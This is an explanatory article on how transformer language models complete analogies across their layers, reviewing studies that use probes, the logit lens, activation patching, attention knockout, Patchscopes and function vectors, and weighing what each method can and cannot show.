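# How analogy completion is distributed across the layers of language models

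## What completing an analogy requires of a transformer

"Paris is to France as Berlin is to" is an analogy with its last term missing. Completing it requires working out an unstated relation (the first item is the capital of the second) and applying it to a new item. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, complete many such analogies correctly. Almost all of these models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similarly built processing steps called layers, from 12 in small research models to 80 or more in large ones. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have tried to find out which layers do which part of an analogy.

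Cognitive scientists usually split analogy-making into encoding the elements, identifying the relation between them and applying that relation to a new element. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied this division to language models. A transformer has two more tasks because of how it works. It processes each word at that word's position in the sentence, so a relation inferred at one position must be moved to the position where the model produces the answer. Its output is always a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), so it must also turn the result into a high score for "Germany". The five tasks are therefore to represent the items, infer the relation, carry it forward, apply it to Berlin and produce the token.

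### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, eight in the Paris example if every word counts as one. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers from a lookup table. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, one layer does this:

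$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ (counting from 0), $a_l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_l$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Because a layer only adds to the stream, it can remove earlier content only by adding the negative of that content.

The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can transform a token's vector but cannot bring in information from other tokens. Attention heads bring in that information. Each head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at the positions it can read, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up "value" vectors from the same positions. The heads in a layer run in parallel. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) examined models including GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each and vectors of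 768 numbers, and Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers of 32 heads each and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

Every activation therefore has two coordinates, a layer and a token position. The claim "layer 15 infers the relation" is incomplete without a position, because layer 15 runs at all eight positions and may do something different at each.

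Position matters all the more because an attention head reads only from the current position and earlier ones, as the equations in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) show. At "Paris" the model has only one city to work from, and the vector there is the same whatever follows. "France" is the earliest position where the model can infer the relation, because both members of the source pair are then available. The model could in principle infer it later, at the link ("as"), "Berlin" or the final "to", because heads at those positions can also read from both "Paris" and "France".

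An attention head reads other positions as they were at the start of its layer, so if a model needs layers 0 to 10 to work out the relation at "France", the final position cannot pick it up before layer 11. The architecture therefore sets some of the order in which the jobs appear, whatever the model has learned. The order is loose, though, because the early layers that work out the relation at "France" can also gather facts about Berlin two tokens later. A chart that averages over positions will show both jobs in the same layers.

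### Tools for observing and for intervening

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations at one layer. For example, they could train a probe on the vectors at "Japan" to distinguish capital prompts, which begin "Tokyo is to Japan", from currency prompts, which begin "yen is to Japan". The token is the same in both cases, so high accuracy means that attention has already moved information from the first item to "Japan". That information could be the relation between the two words or only something about the first word.

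The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. At the final position of the Paris example, it might rank "Berlin" first at layer 20 of some model and "Germany" first at layer 30. The lens works less well at early layers. Rai and colleagues report that in BLOOM, the top token at more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. This is probably because early layers represent information in different coordinates from the last layer, so an early layer may still hold plenty of information that the lens can't decode.

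In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether inputs that share a property are more similar than those that don't. This requires no classifier or vocabulary. For example, four prompts could ask for the capital and the currency of Japan and Peru. If their activations grouped by country at layer 3 and by relation (capital or currency) at layer 15, this would suggest that the relation had come to dominate.

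All three methods observe the model without changing it. A good result shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes too. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these methods for non-experts, makes the same distinction between reading an internal state and intervening on it.

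The standard intervention is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For an analogy, the two prompts could be "Japan is to Tokyo as France is to" and "Japan is to yen as France is to". If replacing the vector at "yen" with the one saved at "Tokyo" changes the answer from "euro" to "Paris", that vector carries the information that led the model to answer "Paris" instead of "euro". Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so this pair can't show which parts of the model process "Japan", which appears in both.

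Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and plot the effect. Before layer 0, copying the vector at "Tokyo" is equivalent to swapping the word, so the answer flips completely. After the last layer, the same copy has no effect because no attention remains to move it to the final position. Patching at the final position instead has no effect before layer 0 and full effect after the last layer. The layers where one curve falls and the other rises show when the information moved, but they are easily misread as showing which layer computed it. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation patched in at a late layer already contains the work of every layer before it.

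Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. For example, one might ablate a single head at the final position and check whether "Germany" is still the model's top prediction. This method is less selective because it removes all the information the head carries, including information unrelated to the analogy. It can also push the model into states that never occurred in training, and a wrong answer is then weak evidence about what the head normally does.

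Restoring one activation in a run that otherwise fails tests whether that activation is sufficient for the correct answer, while spoiling one in a run that otherwise succeeds tests whether it is necessary. Applying a relation requires both the relation and the third item, so if a corrupted prompt has lost both, restoring only one does not recover the answer, even though spoiling either one in a successful run ruins it. But when two heads carry the same relation, spoiling one may change little because the other compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss, which left the measured damage visible but much too small.

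Studies of analogies also use variants of these tools, such as attention knockout and Patchscopes. Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a second prompt so that the model describes the vector's content in words. Other studies use sparse methods such as transcoders to break activations down into features, which are directions with verbal labels.

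### Why activation sizes are hard to compare across layers

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, in the geometric sense that its norm grows. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Each layer adds a vector to a running sum, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the sum will tend to grow unless the additions systematically point against what is already there. *LayerRoPE* (2026) goes further and treats the growth as a sign that the network has learned a kind of code for depth. Dhor and Chen measured it in three models:

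| Model | Layers | Growth per layer | Growth over the range analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 1.111 times | 4.3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.077 times | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 1.326 times | 4.4 times |

Compounding the per-layer growth figures does not give the figures in the other column. Growth by a factor of 1.326 at every layer would come to more than 20,000 times over 36 layers, so the per-layer figure cannot describe the whole depth of the model and is not a valid way to correct a measurement at another layer.

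Because the residual stream grows through the layers, comparisons between layers depend on whether contributions are measured by their raw size or relative to the stream. Current models normalise the stream before each attention or MLP step, so a contribution counts in proportion to the stream's size. A vector that is a large addition in an early layer may be a small one later. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, Csordás and colleagues found (on ten mathematics problems) that attention and MLP outputs grow more slowly than the stream, and that their relative share drops sharply around the middle before rising again in the last few layers. A chart of raw sizes could therefore show a larger contribution from a late layer than from an early one, even if the late layer's contribution is smaller relative to the stream.

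### Three kinds of analogy task

Computers could complete analogies before transformers existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that word vectors learned from text by a small network support a kind of arithmetic. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The relation is an offset between two vectors, and one addition applies it. Because each word has one fixed vector regardless of context, the method doesn't need to move information between positions in a text or divide the work among layers.

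The closest descendants of that test are entity analogies, or proportional analogies, such as the Paris example. Lee and colleagues use items like "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". A model can get these right or wrong for reasons largely unrelated to analogy, so Lee and colleagues applied two filters. They dropped an item if the model could not answer the plain questions behind it (who wrote *Persuasion*, who wrote *1984*), since a failure might then reflect missing knowledge. They also dropped it if the model still gave the right author after they removed Jane Austen, or the whole first pair, from the prompt. The second filter would be especially important for the Paris example, because "Germany" is a likely word near "Berlin" whatever comes before.

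Story analogies require matching situations. In the set that Lee and colleagues adapted, a model reads a source story and chooses between a story with the same structure and a distractor that shares the source's nouns. For instance, missing a train but running into a dear friend resembles getting injured but coming back stronger, because in both cases something good follows from bad luck. No single token completes a story analogy, and the model chooses between given options instead of recalling a name such as "France". The layer where story structure becomes readable may therefore differ from the layer where "capital of" does.

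Analogies based on abstract rules require no world knowledge. Under the rule ABA, the third item repeats the first, so "cup tree cup, lamp fish" continues with "lamp". Under ABB, the third item repeats the second, so "cup tree tree, lamp fish" continues with "fish". These rules relate positions in a sequence, and applying them means copying the right token.

Letter-string analogies are harder, and they can also test skills other than analogy. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested GPT-4 on letter-string analogies in a scrambled alphabet. It did worse than people, but about as well as them when it could write and run code, which it used to look up each letter's position in the new alphabet. Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's difficulty was with counting. Their study was purely behavioural,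 but it suggests that a researcher who traced the failures on such a task to certain layers might have found the layers involved in counting rather than analogy.

### Four tests of a clean boundary

Researchers often summarise their findings by dividing a model into bands, which are runs of adjacent layers that are each assigned one function. Some papers call them phases or stages. Showing that a model contains such a division is harder than drawing it on a chart. From here on, a boundary between two bands is clean if it passes four tests.

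1. Order. The functions appear in the sequence that the task requires, with the relation in place before the model applies it. This is the easiest test to pass, since the architecture enforces part of the sequence by itself.

2. Sharpness. The change from one function to the next happens over a span of layers about as narrow as the method can resolve, and narrow compared with the bands on either side. Lee and colleagues block attention in windows one-fifth of the model deep, which in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B means about ten layers. Windows of that width can show that a function sits in the upper half of a model. They cannot place a border at layer 27.

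3. Causal specificity. Disturbing a band damages its own function and spares the others. Suppose that a study assigns layers 8 to 14 to inferring the relation. Suppressing the activity responsible should stop the model from completing the Paris analogy, yet the model should still be able to complete "Berlin is the capital of", where the prompt names the relation and leaves nothing to infer. Without some such control the test means little, because damage to an early band spoils everything that depends on it. Backup components can also hide real damage.

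4. Generality. The division holds for other prompts, other relations and other models. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result covers only the kind of prompts that went into it. Across models, the usual yardstick is relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, so that layer 12 of 24 corresponds to layer 24 of 48. Csordás and colleagues give some support for this: when they trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The match concerns activations as a whole, however, and a boundary specific to analogies could still fall at different relative depths in the two models.

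## Where the relation is held: token positions and layers

In the analogy "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", the words "author of" never appear, so the relation can exist only in the model's activations. Lee and colleagues looked for it at five positions: the first item ("Persuasion"), the second item ("Jane Austen"), the link ("as"), the third item ("1984") and the final position (the last "to"). They blocked attention to see which positions the answer depends on, decoded the vectors at those positions, and then tried to repair wrong answers.

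### The test set

The entity pairs came from AnalogyKB, a knowledge base of about a million analogies. Lee and colleagues used only the part that draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They dropped relations with several right answers, such as "interested in", and relations whose answers change over time, such as "head of state". They combined the remaining pairs into 50,000 analogies. For each model, they then removed the analogies where the model lacked one of the facts or could produce the answer without the source pair.

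| Model | Layers | Analogies left | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 1,733 | 809 (47%) |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 1,753 | 756 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 2,600 | 1,478 (57%) |

Only 3% to 5% of the analogies remained after filtering. From these, Lee and colleagues drew 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases per model. The models failed on about half of the remaining analogies even though they had learned both facts, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures.

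The filters also limit the set to analogies where the model has to use the source pair, which probably excludes the Paris example. The results may not carry over to easier analogies, where the model can rely on association.

### Blocking attention from the final position

Attention knockout sets a head's match score between the final position and one earlier position to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. The final position can then no longer read from that earlier position in that layer, while the rest of the model runs as usual.

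Lee and colleagues blocked the final position from reading the four earlier positions, one at a time. They did this across a window of adjacent layers, centring the window on each layer in turn. They measured how far accuracy fell on analogies the model normally gets right. Accuracy can't fall on analogies it normally gets wrong, so for those they counted how often the generated text changed.

Blocking the first item made little difference at any depth. The model still needs "Persuasion", since without it there would be no relation to find. Knockout leaves attention between the other positions intact, so information from "Persuasion" can still reach the final position through "Jane Austen". The result suggests that any information the final position needs about the first item has already moved to later positions.

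Blocking the second or the third item noticeably reduced accuracy, mainly in what Lee and colleagues call the mid-upper layers. The effect of the third item is unsurprising, because any question about *1984* depends on reading "1984". The effect of the second item is more informative, because Jane Austen's name matters only in helping to show the relation.

The second item's effect came in slightly earlier layers than the third item's. The architecture does not force this order, since the final position can read from both items in every layer. Knockout cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may first collect the relation and then the item to apply it to, or the vector at "1984" may take longer to prepare, for example because it also has to incorporate the relation from the source pair.

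The link mattered mostly when the model was going to answer wrongly. In those cases, blocking it in early to middle layers often changed the output. Lee and colleagues suggest that the link either received the wrong information from the source pair or received the right information and failed to pass it on. The comparison with correct cases is inexact, though, because the two groups have different measures. In the incorrect group, any change of wording counts, including a change from one wrong answer to another, and low-confidence answers may change more easily.

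### What a window of layers can locate

The window covers one-fifth of the model's depth, which is about ten layers in Qwen2.5-14B, eight in Llama-2-13B, and five or six in Gemma-7B. Lee and colleagues made it this wide because earlier research had found that information moves between positions over several layers. A model that cannot read from a position in one layer may read from it in the next, so blocking a single layer could show no effect even at a position the model depends on.

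Blocking ten layers at a time reduces the resolution of the results. Suppose Qwen2.5-14B transferred information from the second item only in layer 24. Every ten-layer window that included layer 24 would block the transfer, from layers 15–24 through layers 24–33. A chart of accuracy would show a trough ten windows wide, even though the transfer took one layer. A transfer spread over several layers could leave a trough of much the same width, so the width is poor evidence of how gradual the transfer was.

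Differences in timing are easier to detect. If the model read the third item only in layer 27, the second trough would have the same shape as the first but sit three layers later. Even a gap much smaller than the window can therefore appear as a shift between two curves, provided that the curves have similar shapes, so the finding that the second item acts slightly earlier is credible. But the two troughs would overlap in seven of their ten windows, so the chart could not separate a "relation band" from an "item band". Averaging over 500 analogies blurs the chart further if the transfer happens at different layers for different analogies.

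Knockout, like patching, shows at which layer information moves, but not which layer computed it. The relation could be complete at "Jane Austen" by layer 10 of Qwen2.5-14B and stay there until attention moves it to the final position in layer 24. The knockout results therefore give some support for order, one of the four tests of a clean boundary, but cannot settle sharpness, another of the four.

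### Making a vector describe itself

Knockout shows that a position matters but not what it contains, so Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes to read the contents. The experimenter runs the analogy and saves the vector at one position and layer. A second prompt contains a few examples in a fixed format and ends with a placeholder, "x". The experimenter replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue the text. If the saved vector came from "Jane Austen" and the examples pair names with short descriptions, the model might continue with "English novelist".

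Lee and colleagues looked for two types of information, one of which was attributive information. This concerns an item by itself, such as the fact that Jane Austen was a novelist. To test for it, they used examples that pair a name with a description, such as Syria with "Country in the Middle East". They then retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs about each item and extracted the names in them. A description passed this lenient test if it mentioned at least one of those names.

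Relational information is about how two items are connected. Here the examples give two items and their relation, such as Japan and Tokyo with "capital of". To test the second item, the last line reads "Persuasion is to x", with the saved vector in place of "x". The test succeeds if the model writes "author of".

Attributive information was present at the second and third items in both correct and incorrect cases, and it lasted through the mid-upper layers before dropping sharply. Relational information was common in correct cases but much rarer in incorrect ones. At the second item it rose and fell together with attributive information, but at the third item it stayed readable into the upper layers. So when a model fails on the *1984* analogy, it typically still represents both items adequately but not the connection between them.

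The third item, "1984", carries relational information even though it is not part of the source pair. Attention may move the relation from "Jane Austen" to "1984", where the model combines it with the new item before the result reaches the final position. If so, no single position holds the relation.

The relational test has a flaw, however. The prompt "Persuasion is to x" supplies the first item in plain text, so even if the saved vector contained only Jane Austen's identity, the model could work out "author of" from the two names while answering the test. For the third item, the prompt supplies George Orwell, who does not appear in the original analogy. The success rates may therefore overstate how often the saved vector contained the relation.

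The gap between correct and incorrect cases is harder to explain away. The models knew the facts in both groups, and attributive information was intact in both, so working out the relation afresh should succeed about equally often. An alternative explanation would require the groups to differ in some other way, such as the incorrect group containing more obscure pairs or harder relations. Even so, being able to read out a relation does not show that the model can reuse it in other prompts, as research on function vectors claims it can.

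### Repairing wrong answers

If a model fails because it has not extracted the relation, a better source pair should help. Lee and colleagues tested this on the relations "official language of", "author of" and "composer of". For each analogy the model had failed, they replaced the source pair with one chosen at random from the analogies with the same relation that it had completed correctly. For example, if the model failed to name the author of *1984* when given *Persuasion* and Jane Austen as the source pair, they might replace that pair with another book and its author.

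For the analogies that still failed, they copied the activation vector at the second item into the link, trying every combination of source and destination layers. They did this to deliver the relation directly to the link, in case the model had extracted it but not passed it on.

| Model | Layers | Fixed by a new source pair | Remaining failures fixed by the patch | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
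| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |

The patch percentages apply only to the failures that the new source pair did not fix. In Gemma-7B, 61.6% of failures remained, and the patch fixed 38.1% of those, or 23.5% of the original total.

The patch worked best when the source vector came from a layer no later than the middle of the model and went into an early layer of the link. Lee and colleagues infer that the link needs several more layers to process the patched vector. This agrees with the knockout result that the link affects wrong answers in early to middle layers.

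They conclude that these models have difficulty extracting a relation and, separately, applying it. People, by contrast, mostly struggle to find the relation, and once they have it, they apply it fairly easily. The conclusion is plausible, but both experiments probably make the two difficulties look more separate than they are.

The first experiment included only failures, so the score could only go up. Any change to a prompt will flip some answers, a few of them to the correct one by chance. The result would be more convincing alongside the reverse swap, which puts source pairs from failed analogies into successful ones. The new pair may also simply have been a more famous example, rather than one that led to better extraction in general.

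Lee and colleagues reported the patch's gain for the pair of layers where it was highest. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 × 48 = 2,304 possible pairs, and choosing the best one after seeing the results makes the gain look larger than it would be on new analogies. Choosing the layers on one half of the failures and measuring the gain on the other half would give a fairer estimate. The patch also moves the vector to a new position and gives the model more layers in which to process it, so a successful repair does not show which of these changes the model needed.

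### Information that arrives too late

A related failure occurs in two-step questions. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first work out that the performer is John Lennon, the "bridge" between the two facts, and then find his spouse, Yoko Ono. These prompts state the relations and omit an entity, which is nearly the reverse of an analogy, where the entities are given and the relation is missing. In both, the model has to work out something unstated before it can take the next step.

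Biran and colleagues built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and filtered out shortcuts in much the same way. They used Patchscopes to record the first layer at which each entity became readable. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity (John Lennon in the "Imagine" example) became readable at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") at layer 7.7 on average. The answer became readable at the final position at layer 16.9 on average. These averages cover only the cases where decoding worked, 49% for the bridge and 71% for the answer. Knockout and other methods indicated that information moved between the two positions mostly in the middle layers, though the knockout window was again wide, at seven layers.

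A model may identify Lennon only after it has passed the layers that store the fact about his marriage, and it cannot go back to use them. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same token position in an earlier layer, and ran the model again from there. The model then goes through the layers in between a second time, with the result of the first step available.

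Back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The criterion was even more generous than in the link experiment, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked for that question. They say the method is not yet practical, since one would have to know the right layers in advance. Still, it shows that in many failures the model had the information it needed but processed it in the wrong place or too late.

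The direct evidence for lateness is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and 11.9 in incorrect ones. Three of the other five models also showed a delay, but in Llama 2 7B it was only 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in incorrect cases. Lateness may therefore explain some failures in some models, but not all of them.

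The link patch in analogies resembles back-patching, since it also took vectors from as late as the middle layers and worked best when inserting them into early layers. Its success is consistent with the relation reaching the link too late to be useful. This is an interpretation, because Lee and colleagues did not measure when the relation reaches the link in successful and failed completions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the order of steps holds more widely in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with two to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, two-step questions followed the expected order. The bridge was readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer was readable at the final position at layer 10.1. With four steps the order reversed, and the final answer was readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

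Liu and colleagues explain this as recall followed by selection. In their account, early layers recall many facts that the whole question makes likely, including possible answers, and attention in deeper layers selects the relevant one, so a model need not finish one step before starting the next. They argue that knockout and back-patching also fit this account, because both change how much the early layers recall. Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy, but Liu and colleagues found the reversal in the four-step questions with and without filtering.

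The two-step result, in which the usual order held, is the closer comparison because an analogy has one unstated step. The four-step result matters because an answer readable in an early layer could come from association with the words of the prompt. The layer at which something becomes readable therefore does not by itself show when the model completed a step.

Training also affects when each step happens. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trained model in which the logit lens shows a transition at layer 5. By then the bridge already has a high probability, and the second step follows. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) concludes that when a model learns facts through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, the fine-tuning itself makes the bridge appear late. If so, the layer at which a step finishes depends partly on how the model learned the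 facts, and the same step could finish at different layers for two analogies with the same relation.

### Matching whole stories

Lee and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned versions of the models could distinguish the analogous story from the distractor in 360 questions from the StoryAnalogy dataset. Each model saw every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and had to choose correctly both times. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. Gemma-2-9B-it got 61%, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 55% and Llama-2-13b-chat 42%.

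For the first analysis, they paired each source story with its analogous story and with its distractor. They recorded every attention head's output at the last token of each pair and trained linear probes to tell the two types of pair apart. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, accuracy was somewhat above chance in early layers and averaged 82.9% across layers 20 to 30 (relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.6). In Llama-2-13b-chat, which has 40 layers, accuracy peaked earlier, in the early to middle layers, so the relative depth of the peak varies between models.

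The probe may have had an easier task than recognising analogies. The distractors share nouns with the source story, while the analogous stories share few words with it. A classifier could therefore separate the two by labelling pairs with few repeated words as analogous. The gradual rise through the layers shows that the distinction takes some processing to form, but not whether it is based on structure or vocabulary.

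The second analysis compares the stories token by token. Lee and colleagues introduced the Mutual Alignment Score (MAS), which counts how many tokens in two stories are each other's closest match. At a given layer, they compute the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, between every token in one story and every token in the other. A pair counts if each token is the other's best match. The score divides the number of such pairs by the length of the shorter story:

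$$\text{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the two stories. Take two invented stories of three tokens each, "water floods house" and "air enters lungs", with these made-up similarities:

| | air | enters | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **floods** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **house** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

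"Water" and "air" are each other's best match, so they count as a mutual pair. So do "house" and "lungs". The best match for "floods" is also "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "floods" has no partner. Two mutual pairs out of a possible three give a score of 0.67. If the distractor scored 0.33 at the same layer, the difference of 0.33 would show that the source story aligns better with the analogous story than with the distractor.

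When the model chose correctly, the analogous story scored higher than the distractor throughout the model, most of all in the middle layers. When it chose incorrectly, the distractor scored higher in most layers, and the analogous story had only a slight advantage in the middle ones. Alignment therefore correlates with the model's choice, and both the score and the probe point to the middle layers. Neither analysis changed anything inside the model, so neither shows that alignment causes the choice.

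The score is also a simplified version of what cognitive scientists mean by structural alignment. To them, water should correspond to air because water stands in the same relation to the house as air does to the lungs. MAS counts each pair of tokens separately and doesn't measure whether the relations between them match, so tokens could pair up because they have similar meanings or grammatical roles.

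In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found no peak in the middle layers for a similar task. They used short stories that illustrate proverbs and treated two stories as analogous if they shared a proverb. Using probes on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (16, 28 and 32 layers), they ranked candidate stories by how well each matched a given story. Single layers scored between 0.33 and 0.35 on mean average precision, a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, and combining all layers did no better.

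This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because McGovern and colleagues processed each story separately, so the model could not compare two stories, whereas Lee and colleagues put both stories into one input. The middle-layer peak may reflect the comparison itself rather than a stored summary of each story's structure. The models also differ, and a signal this weak is little evidence of where story structure would appear in a model that represented it well.

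McGovern and colleagues also had the probes find parallel phrases in Latin sermons, and this task shows more clearly how layer charts can mislead. Probe scores rose from about 0.73 in the first layers to above 0.90 in layers 8 to 15. That rise need not reflect the gradual development of an abstract skill, because a baseline that used only the distance between phrases in the text scored 0.98, as parallel phrases tend to be close together. When the researchers asked the 1-billion-parameter model to rank the phrases, it scored 0.18, against 0.93 for a probe on its activations, so the model made almost no use of information that the probe could read.

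## How the relation is represented: function vectors and concept vectors

If a model has extracted the relation between Paris and France, a researcher should be able to copy that relation as a vector and add it to a prompt that contains only "Berlin", and the model should then produce "Germany". This is a stricter test than decoding the relation from the model's activations.

Most research on such vectors uses in-context learning, where the prompt gives examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. The prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" is in effect an analogy with two source pairs. Researchers usually give three to fifteen pairs, which makes the relation less ambiguous than in a four-term analogy.

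### Ranking heads and summing their outputs

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads, since heads move information between positions. For each task $t$ and each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they ran a set of prompts $P_t$ that demonstrate the task and averaged the head's output at the final position:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

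They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent relation. While the model processed this corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

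Suppose that "dirty" has a probability of 2% after a corrupted antonym prompt, and 7% once the researcher replaces one head's output. That head's CIE on this prompt is 0.05. Averaging over all corrupted prompts and all tasks gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE). The heads with the highest AIE form a set $A$, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

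Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, they used 10 of the 448 heads (28 layers of 16). These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the final position they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small" in the prompt above).

To test the vectors, they gave the model a query with no examples and added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the final token position, in a layer about a third of the way through the model.

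| Model | Layers | Vector added at layer | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 9 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 15 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures are averages over six relations, including antonyms and capitals. They cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore.

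### Where adding the vector stops working

Adding a function vector works in early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply to almost nothing in late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers further computation instead of directly raising the score of the right word. The residual stream carries an addition forward, so a direct effect should be just as strong in the last layers. Part of the drop could also come from the growth of the residual stream, which makes the vector relatively smaller in late layers.

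Their argument from antonyms doesn't depend on depth. Suppose a fixed offset $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". Adding it twice would lead back to "big", so $2v = 0$ and the offset would do nothing. Yet one antonym vector does produce opposites in both directions, so the layers after the addition must respond differently to the two words.

The relation must reach the final position by roughly the layer where the vector stops working, or the remaining layers can't apply it. The experiment supplies the complete vector all at once, even though it is summed from heads in different layers, so the relation may normally arrive earlier or more gradually.

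Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect using the whole residual stream at one position. Their prompts end with a query and an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced "Corn" with a dummy query such as "Plum", so that the vector could not contain the real query, and saved the vector at the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the vector at the arrow after layer $L$ with the saved one.

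In this procedure, the layers up to $L$ turn the examples into a task vector, and the layers after $L$ apply it to the query. With the best choice of $L$, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy across 18 tasks. In LLaMA 13B, which has 40 layers, accuracy at naming countries' capitals was 84% with the task vector, 86% with the examples and 17% with neither. Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt while inserting the vector for another. When the examples showed the next-letter task and the vector came from the capitalisation task, the model answered with the capital letter 77% of the time. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector, even when the prompt contained conflicting examples.

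The division at $L$ is partly a product of the method. Accuracy must be highest at some layer, whether the model switches from inferring to applying within one layer or over ten, so the existence of a best $L$ doesn't show how sharp the switch is. Hendel and colleagues also report that LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers all peaked at a similar layer, which complicates comparisons by relative depth. If the layer number stays about the same, the peak's relative depth in the 60-layer model is about half that in the 32-layer model.

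How the model forms the task vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

### From many examples to one source pair

A four-term analogy gives only one example of its relation. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, adapted function vectors to this harder case. Their problems included 40 "far" analogies, such as "blindness : sight :: poverty : ?", where the two pairs come from different domains. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 8B had the right word among its top five answers for 57.5% of these problems, and GPT-2 Medium did for 22.5%.

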